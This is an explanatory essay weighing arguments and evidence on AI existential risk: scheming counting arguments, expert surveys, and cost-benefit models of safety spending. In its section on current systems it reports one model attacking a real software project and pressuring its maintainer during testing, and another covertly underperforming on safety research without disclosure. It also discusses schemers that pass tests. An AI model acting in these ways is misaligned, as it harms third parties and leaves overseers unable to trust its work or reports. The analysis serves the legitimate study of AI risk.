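People who argue that AI is an existential risk also say that many different goals give a machine a reason to seek power. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains this step before criticising the argument as a whole. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but both projects use energy, and if there isn't enough for both, each person does better by controlling the supply. The same is true of any goal that more resources would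 help to achieve, including goals that sound harmless.

The last claim is that few of the futures a machine might steer towards are good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point, but that current methods give people very little ability to choose what future those AIs steer towards. The AIs could take many directions, they write, and "most directions aren't good".

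In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. The prediction would be absurd even though a writer could fill a book with stories that end this way, because it picks out one narrow result that nothing is pushing the world towards. They think a future in which a superintelligence treats people well is also too narrow a result to expect.

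Those who expect AI to cause human extinction are mostly not afraid of a bleak or dystopian future, because they think people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. On this view, an AI that could build better workers would have no reason to enslave people. If this view is right, the symmetry argument considers the wrong bad outcome, and the hope of peace offsets extinction no more easily than it offsets dystopia.

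Proponents of the whale example acknowledge an important exception, which is that a narrow outcome can come about if the dominant forces in the world are trying to achieve it. Almost every way of arranging ten thousand bricks fails to make a house, yet builders make houses all the time. AI developers are likewise trying to produce systems that are useful and don't hurt people, whereas nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. So the argument depends on the claim that developers have very little control over what they get, which most of its critics dispute.

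### Whether training picks goals at random

Reasoning from "most possible goals are bad" to "this machine's goals will probably be bad" is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: if the space we are drawing from contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. This looks much like the principle of indifference and has similar problems.

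Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this style of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They focused on the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version, which concerns "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. Carlsmith reasoned that an AI that really shares those aims must have a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal and still do well in training by pretending. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

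Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Developers train a neural network by showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, to reduce its errors. The network may learn the real pattern, or it may "overfit", meaning that it fits the examples perfectly but gives nonsense for anything new. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and virtually all of those functions are useless on the remaining sums. Judging by that count, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

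Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks by rewarding them for failing on new data. These networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on anything else. They lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

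The parody works against an argument that counts functions. In the comments, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version that counts settings of the network's parameters instead. Many settings compute the same function, and far more compute a simple function than a complicated one, so someone who counts settings should expect the network to learn addition. The corrected count could still favour bad goals, because a simple goal can be bad.

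Another commenter pointed out a more serious difference between overfitting and scheming. An overfitted network fails on new sums, whereas a competent schemer answers every test correctly because doing so helps it achieve its goals later. Neural networks' success on new data therefore can't show that training avoids schemers.

A third commenter, more sympathetic to Belrose and Pope, cited a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, but it learned the wrong goal, which was to run to the right. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. They could correct the goal because they could move the coin and watch what happened. It is harder to set up a similar test of what a machine would do with control of an army.

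Belrose and Pope also offer some direct evidence against scheming. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue that it is no longer being tested. Even if their figure of 0.1% is right, it covers only one route to catastrophe. A government could use perfectly obedient machines to enslave a population, and a company could deliberately give a machine a badly chosen goal.

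### Goals, customers and power

The argument for default catastrophe also depends on the assumption that advanced AI will pursue goals relentlessly. Grace thinks the term "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of behaviour. An ideal maximiser always does whatever best serves its goal, so it has a reason to control anything that might affect the result. She describes a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Her example at the other extreme is a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house very reliably, and in that sense it has a goal, but it would not look for strange new ways to achieve it.

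A machine also needs long-term goals to have much to gain from taking over the world. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game, for example, has no reason to spend it gathering resources for better chess in future. Grace suspects that customers will seldom pay for goals that reach a century ahead.

She expects the market to favour systems that are far from ideal maximisers. If maximisers do terrible damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrong, they should also cause their owners a lot of smaller trouble, and buyers will avoid them. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

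This is a good reason to expect selection for useful behaviour, but customers select only against harm that they notice and that falls on them. Grace herself expects companies to build more relentless systems than would be best for society, since some of the damage falls on other people. One of the reassuring futures she described in 2022 has also not happened. In it, most demand was for systems that turn one piece of text or one picture into another without pursuing a goal. By 2026, developers were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

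Grace also doubts that a small error in a machine's values would be a disaster. People's values differ, so a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than another person deciding the future. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, and that a machine whose goals left out boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace answers that people leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, but that networks trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

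The comparison with faces strongly supports the claim that AI systems can learn what people value, and they can now describe those values in great detail. But a system can know what people value without acting on it. It is also not very comforting that a machine might be no worse than a randomly chosen human, since few people would want to give such a person unlimited power.

A machine with bad goals would also need the means to act on them, and Grace thinks people overrate what intelligence alone can do. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because millions of people have built up knowledge and organisation over time. Building the atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So a single machine somewhat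 cleverer than any person probably couldn't overpower humanity in a week. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity has already learned and at coordinating with each other, so thousands of them working together would be more like a society than a single genius.

### Conflict without catastrophe

Other critics accept that powerful machines might have goals that conflict with people's, but argue that creatures with conflicting goals often find a tolerable arrangement in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish hurt each other now and then but mostly keep apart, and people almost completely ignore plankton. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate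 crops.

These examples show that a difference in power does not have to end in destruction, but they are less useful as a guide to the odds. Any list of how people get along with other species today leaves out the species people have already wiped out, and many rainforest animals have suffered badly from human indifference. Rival gangs and companies often avoid all-out war because the weaker side could still do a lot of damage, which may not be true of people facing a superintelligence. Some of these arrangements are also tolerable only for animals. If machines looked after humans as humans look after cats, everyone might be well fed, but living that way permanently would be an existential catastrophe on the wide definition.

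People who make this case sometimes add that greater ability would make it easier for a machine to destroy humanity and also easier to avoid or cooperate with it, so the odds should stay as they are in nature. This smaller version of the symmetry argument has the same flaw, because one option could become easier by more than the other.

### What current systems have done

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. Data from current AI systems can test some claims on both sides.

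Some of the best evidence that AI can bring benefits comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read one group's scans with help from AI, while two radiologists read each scan in the other group without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

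The trial was large and randomized, so it is much better evidence than a developer's promises. But the AI had one narrow task, and doctors were there to check its work, so the trial supports optimism about supervised tools more than about machines that run things by themselves. It also shows that people can have some of AI's benefits without building a superintelligence.

There is also evidence that developers' control is imperfect. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, and it says the incident did no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario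 many times. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

The model could recognise the harm but went ahead anyway. The comparison with faces leaves out this gap between knowing and acting. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which may mean that Anthropic's training had improved. Their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

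*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as research on making AI safer than on matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks, and didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

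The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Quietly doing a poor job on a dubious assignment is very different from plotting to seize power. But the behaviour depended on how people described the task, and it emerged in training, apparently unintentionally. That makes it harder to rely on networks' general tendency to behave alike in similar situations. It also weakens the argument from the market, because customers can't reject a product over a fault they don't notice.

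None of this evidence gives a probability of catastrophe. The institute and OpenAI were looking for failures, so the cases they found don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. A far more capable system might understand its makers' wishes better, or it might be better at hiding that it ignores them. Good behaviour in present systems is just as hard to extrapolate from, because a machine that would seize power if it could has reason to behave well until it can.

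Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.5 to the idea that current methods will produce trustworthy superintelligence and 0.5 to the idea that they will produce a schemer. She thinks a trustworthy system would pass a certain set of tests 95% of the time and a schemer 90% of the time. If the system passes, her credence that it is trustworthy should become

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

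The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any test that a schemer is nearly as likely to pass as an honest system.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Observed behaviour leaves so much open that many people turn to expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed survey that asked about good and bad outcomes together, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI research venues. The survey asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the results for the 2,704 people who answered this question.

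| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, people soon flourish far more) | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| About neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 52% for the two good outcomes and 27% for the two bad ones, so on average these researchers thought good outcomes about twice as likely as bad. This favours the optimists, but the survey did not measure how bad the worst outcome would be compared with how good the best would be.

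In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Over a third of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Of a smaller group asked about safety research, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, so many respondents probably expected AI to go well and still wanted more work on its risks.

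The median answer for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, as ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such bias by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance. Only about one in ten respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four questions about outcomes like extinction produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%.

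The survey answers were not entirely coherent. One group gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 47% said 10% or more. A second group gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and 51% said 10% or more. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. The difference is small enough to be chance, but wording has had much larger effects on other questions. In the same survey, people who named the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing chose dates about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which two ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI produced estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million.

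AI experts may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This may be because studying the subject makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

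Nobody has a record of correctly predicting what superintelligence does, since it has never existed. Forecasters can build up a record on nearer questions, but in one recent case they underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts in April and May how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours, so most of the increase predicted by December had already happened. This doesn't show that experts are too hopeful or too gloomy about the consequences of AI, but it does suggest caution about any forecast that relies on having plenty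 of time.

### Newer surveys

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), but only 42.0% of the public. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

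A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about the risk of catastrophe, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figure was 10%, out of a total of 15% for catastrophes from any cause. So a panel that mostly expected AI to be good for the country over twenty years also saw it as the main source of catastrophic risk by 2100 if progress is rapid.

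These figures leave out lasting enslavement, which could happen without mass death, and they include disasters that humanity would survive. The institute did ask about a related but milder outcome, and the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Other groups can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University, which adapted a 2023 question to AI researchers about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Before the event began, the median audience member chose the range from 40% to 60%, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. People who come to an event about existential risk are likely to be worried already, the organisers had changed the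 question's wording, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Some of those who chose the middle range may also have meant only that they had no idea.

We would have little reason to trust an average across such different groups, so it is more useful to know why they differ. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which covers science and technology. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. Podcasts tend to invite people with strong opinions, so neutrality is probably more common elsewhere. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly because they had different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less because they had different values.

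Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who compiled the catalogue of sceptical arguments. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way. For example, he thinks everyone will have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, and that people would get no second chance after a mistake. People can observe how gradually AI improves, but it is much harder to find out safely whether they could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, because the only direct test is to lose control of one.

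## What reducing the risk is worth when good and bad outcomes balance

Surveys and experiments don't settle the probability of catastrophe, so someone who makes the symmetry argument can still maintain that the good and bad outcomes balance. If they balance exactly, she can be neutral about whether anyone builds advanced AI, but reducing the risk would still be worth something. How much it is worth depends on the stakes.

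### The value of a small cut in the risk

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if someone builds advanced AI, G the gain if it goes well and L the loss if it goes badly, both measured against never building it. To keep the sum simple, assume that it must go either well or badly. The expected value of building it is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

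p = G/(G + L).

The break-even risk is 1/2 if the gain and the loss are equal, 2/3 if the gain is twice the loss, and 1/10 if the loss is nine times the gain.

Now suppose that people do something that lowers p by a small amount d. The expected value becomes

(1 − p + d)G − (p − d)L = (1 − p)G − pL + d(G + L).

The cut is therefore worth d(G + L), whatever p was initially. Gain and loss are added because the probability taken from catastrophe goes to the good outcome, so people are both less likely to suffer the loss and more likely to get the gain.

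| Case | p | G | L | Expected value | After cutting p by 0.01 | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger gain | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Both stakes ten times larger | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Doubling the gain makes building AI more attractive, and it also makes reducing the risk more valuable. The possibility that AI could bring a wonderful peace is therefore a reason to work harder at preventing enslavement, since people who end up enslaved also miss out on the peace. If the gain and the loss both grow tenfold, the expected value stays at zero, but the same reduction in risk becomes ten times as valuable.

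The calculation changes a little if there is a third possible outcome, in which AI makes no great difference either way. If the probability taken from catastrophe goes to this third outcome, the reduction in risk is worth only dL, which is 1 in the case of equal stakes. A clumsy precaution could even do harm. If it moved one percentage point from catastrophe and two from the good outcome to the third outcome, the expected value would fall by 1.

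### When a cut is worth nothing

The formula assumes that someone will build AI, so it can overstate the value of reducing risk for a society that is able and willing to refuse, since that society can always get zero by refusing. Suppose that G and L are both 100 and p is 0.6, so that building has an expected value of −20. Cutting p to 0.59 raises this to −18, but the society still refuses and gains nothing. Cutting p to 0.45 raises it to +10, so the society builds AI and is better off by 10, whereas the formula gives 30.

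This exception doesn't help the symmetry argument, because when good and bad outcomes balance exactly, even the smallest reduction in risk makes building AI worthwhile. It matters more to pessimists, because someone who puts p at 0.9 and believes humanity could stop building AI has good reason to work for a halt before modest improvements in safety.

Tyler Cowen's central point against Scott Alexander was that AI development is happening anyway. If he is right, no society can refuse it, so the exception never applies and every reduction in the risk has its full value.

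### Existential hope

Some philosophers have tried to treat extreme gains and extreme losses equally. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. This is an existential catastrophe from the start on their definition, because most of the expected value is lost when the regime takes over. If the definition required permanent loss, nobody could say whether it was one until the regime had fallen or outlasted humanity.

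If humanity did escape, it would regain much of that value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably another example. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, the positive counterpart of existential risk.

These definitions make hope a full counterpart of risk, which should appeal to someone who makes the symmetry argument. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should seek eucatastrophes just as they should try to avoid catastrophes, so hope adds a second reason to act without cancelling the first.

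In many cases, the same action both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves imagines that the future will be far better if some claim is true than if it is false. The claim might be that advanced AI will be friendly. If this is neither almost certain nor almost impossible, it would be a eucatastrophe if it turned out true and a catastrophe if it turned out false, so making it more likely does both. If the claim is already nearly certain, making it more likely still reduces existential risk but no longer increases existential hope, because its turning out true would be little better than people expected.

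Greaves leaves open whether people can do much to bring about any plausible eucatastrophes. If there are few such eucatastrophes, people should spend most of their effort on preventing catastrophes, even though gains and losses count equally.

### How much to spend

Deciding how much effort to put into reducing AI risk requires comparing the value of the reduction with its cost. The economist Charles Jones studied how much risk would be worth taking to develop AI. In a later paper, he assumes that companies will develop it regardless and asks how much people should pay to make it safer.

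In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. He then notes that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

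In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single, one-off risk of extinction. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does no more good there than it would if they consumed it. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, this means

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it plausibly at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% over two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180 years of consumption. The result is

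0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

To get a more exact answer, he has to assume how much spending reduces the risk. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also assumes that people care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

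| Change to the baseline | Best spending each year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| People can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

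Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, the best level falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value, with everything else unchanged. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

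However, the results in his March 2025 draft look too high on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. By his opening calculation, removing the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000, and this programme removes a third of it. The results seem too high because the model treats ten years of reduced consumption as a single period but measures the value of life in single years, so it counts ten years of spending as one. The 1.8% figure has the same problem if the spending lasts ten years.

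Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and, in the baseline of a 1% risk, lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. On these numbers the best amount to spend is nothing. If the risk is 5%, the median probability AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome in 2023, the same spending would lower it by 1.25 points, which is worth $125,000. So Jones's approach still supports heavy spending if the risk is several per cent, or if people give enough weight to future generations, but his case for spending so much on a 1% risk is doubtful.

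Jones points out that if AI makes people richer, the life they stand to lose is worth more, so they should spend more on protecting it. This result does not depend on the model's units. AI's benefits make safety more valuable here for the same reason that G appears in d(G + L).

### Wanting to build AI and paying to make it safer

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider both whether to build AI and how much safety is worth. They compare a future in which AI never takes over with one in which it does and the economy grows explosively. The catastrophe is extinction, after which welfare is zero. Here L is all the welfare of a future without an AI takeover, G is whatever AI adds to that, and the break-even risk is still G/(G + L).

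Suppose that consumption would grow by 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and that welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay. The highest extinction risk that people should accept in exchange for AI then depends heavily on their risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast extra gains lose value. The limit is about 45% if γ is 1, but 0.28% if γ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner think is more realistic.

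They then suppose that nobody can halt AI, and ask what share of consumption people should give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk. With γ at 1 and the other assumptions unchanged, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption. The same people would have chosen to go ahead with AI at any risk below 45%, so even people who strongly favour building AI would give up most of their consumption to make it safer.

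A price of seven eighths of consumption is less absurd than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so paying that price is like waiting seven more years to reach any given level of wealth. Few people could live on an eighth of their income in the meantime, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much the risk matters than as a budget. Even for a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the price is at least 10% of consumption.

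We can be much more confident that removing the risk is worth a great deal than about what risk is low enough to accept. Both results depend on the level of consumption at which life has no value, and the published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If the ratio were 100, the 0.28% would rise to about 6%, while the 87.5% would fall only to about 77%.

In practice, people spend very little on reducing the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Paradox of Doom* that this is partly because a threat of extinction makes people more impatient. Someone who doubts that there will be a future has less reason to invest in it, so a greater threat can lead to less effort to prevent extinction. In the formula, this doubt reduces both G and L.

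### Does effort lower the risk?

All of this assumes that effort can reduce the risk. Some small-scale evidence suggests it can. Langosco and colleagues, for example, corrected their program's mistaken goal by moving the coin in a few of its training games. But nobody knows how much a given amount of safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe. The economist Li Gan studies this uncertainty in two papers about a single AI company during the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts.

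*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the company would normally put half its computing power into making AI more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety. Its illustrative 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51% and gives customers 11.5% less service than they would otherwise have had. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

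If G and L are both 100, cutting the risk from 75% to 51% is worth 48, and cutting it from 25% to 14% is worth 22. But a society that could refuse to build AI would gain nothing from the larger cut, because building AI at 51% risk still has an expected value of −2.

These results depend on how productive safety research is. With no measurements to use, Gan (2026) chose a figure to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines what happens if that figure is wrong. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the risk from each company to about 1% a month. In Gan's scenario, the risk from the most advanced model would be about 57 times a limit of this size, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. If the true productivity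 is less than 57% of that, the company would have to delay AI by more than a year to stay under the limit.

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which further complicates the calculation. Gan finds that a fixed plan for dividing computing power loses little when nobody knows how well safety research works, unless the research has this side effect.

Not knowing how well effort works reduces its value but doesn't remove it. If a project has an even chance of lowering p by two percentage points and an even chance of doing nothing, it lowers p by one point on average, which is still worth 2 when G and L are both 100. Its expected value would be zero only if it also had a serious chance of making things worse.

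### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work might make an eventual AI failure worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because a better grip only means that she falls from higher up. Safety measures may similarly prevent some early AI failures, so that developers go on to more powerful systems and the failure that finally comes is worse.

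The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to the hard-to-believe conclusion that we shouldn't take safety measures.

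The formula d(G + L) leaves this possibility out because it treats L as fixed. If effort lowers p by d but also increases the loss by an amount K, its value is

d(G + L) − (p − d)K.

Suppose effort lowers p from 0.5 to 0.45, and G and L both start at 100. If the loss grows to 120, the effort is still worth 1, but if the loss grows to 130, the effort is worth −3.5. If failure is certain whatever anyone does, as the philosophers' first premise holds, then d is zero and effort can only increase the loss.

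Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting as a failure any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, and it is easy to believe that AI will eventually cause one. Optimists reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that powerful machines can do great damage at random, while near-perfect safety requires very fine control. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, danger would sometimes be ahead.

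The long-run chance of failure depends on whether the yearly risk can keep falling. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of a failure ever happening is about 19%. If the yearly risk can never fall below 1%, a failure becomes more than 99% likely within about 460 years. The point about fallible people therefore supports the first premise, but only over a long time. Safety measures that delayed a disaster for centuries would give people centuries of benefits first.

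One objection to the second premise is that people can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues think this is even harder than prevention, as it is easier to make a ripple in a pond than to undo it. But they accept ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, and they agree that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. Some AI safety work is probably more like the handles than the chalk. For example, a reliable way to shut down a system would help both before and after it went wrong.

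Judging everything by the first failure also gives the wrong answer in an example the philosophers themselves discuss. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack worse, because the first attack is then on the town. They answer that real cases are less clear, since the destruction of the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. This is hard to reconcile with their reply to people who hope to learn from failures, which is that institutions would learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

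Others who worry about AI also doubt that an early disaster would help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such disaster to come from a much less intelligent system, and think people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might ask permission to rush ahead with an AI that defends against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which considers pandemics, military accidents and cyberattacks, also concludes that quite possibly no early disaster would lead to an adequate response. If they are right, letting AI fail early would mostly add another disaster to the later ones.

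Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that AI's benefits could outweigh even a terrible failure by arguing that each possible benefit has a competing harm. For example, an AI able to cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. This repeats the symmetry argument, which is no stronger here. They reason differently about aircraft, accepting the usual view that the benefits of air travel are worth it even though they allow that safety checklists may have led to larger planes and deadlier crashes.

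The argument is most convincing against safety work that mainly makes AI easier to sell. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if a system seems safe, investors put in more money and developers move faster. The argument is much weaker against efforts to slow or stop AI development. When someone posted their abstract on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the main safety measure people were calling for was a halt, which is more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues don't recommend indifference, and they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their conclusion might support.

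## How large a gain would offset a catastrophe

In most of the examples so far, the gain from advanced AI and the loss from a catastrophe were assumed to be the same size. But outcomes that sound like opposites can differ greatly in size. Few people with a comfortable income, for example, would toss a coin for sudden riches or sudden death.

### Diminishing returns

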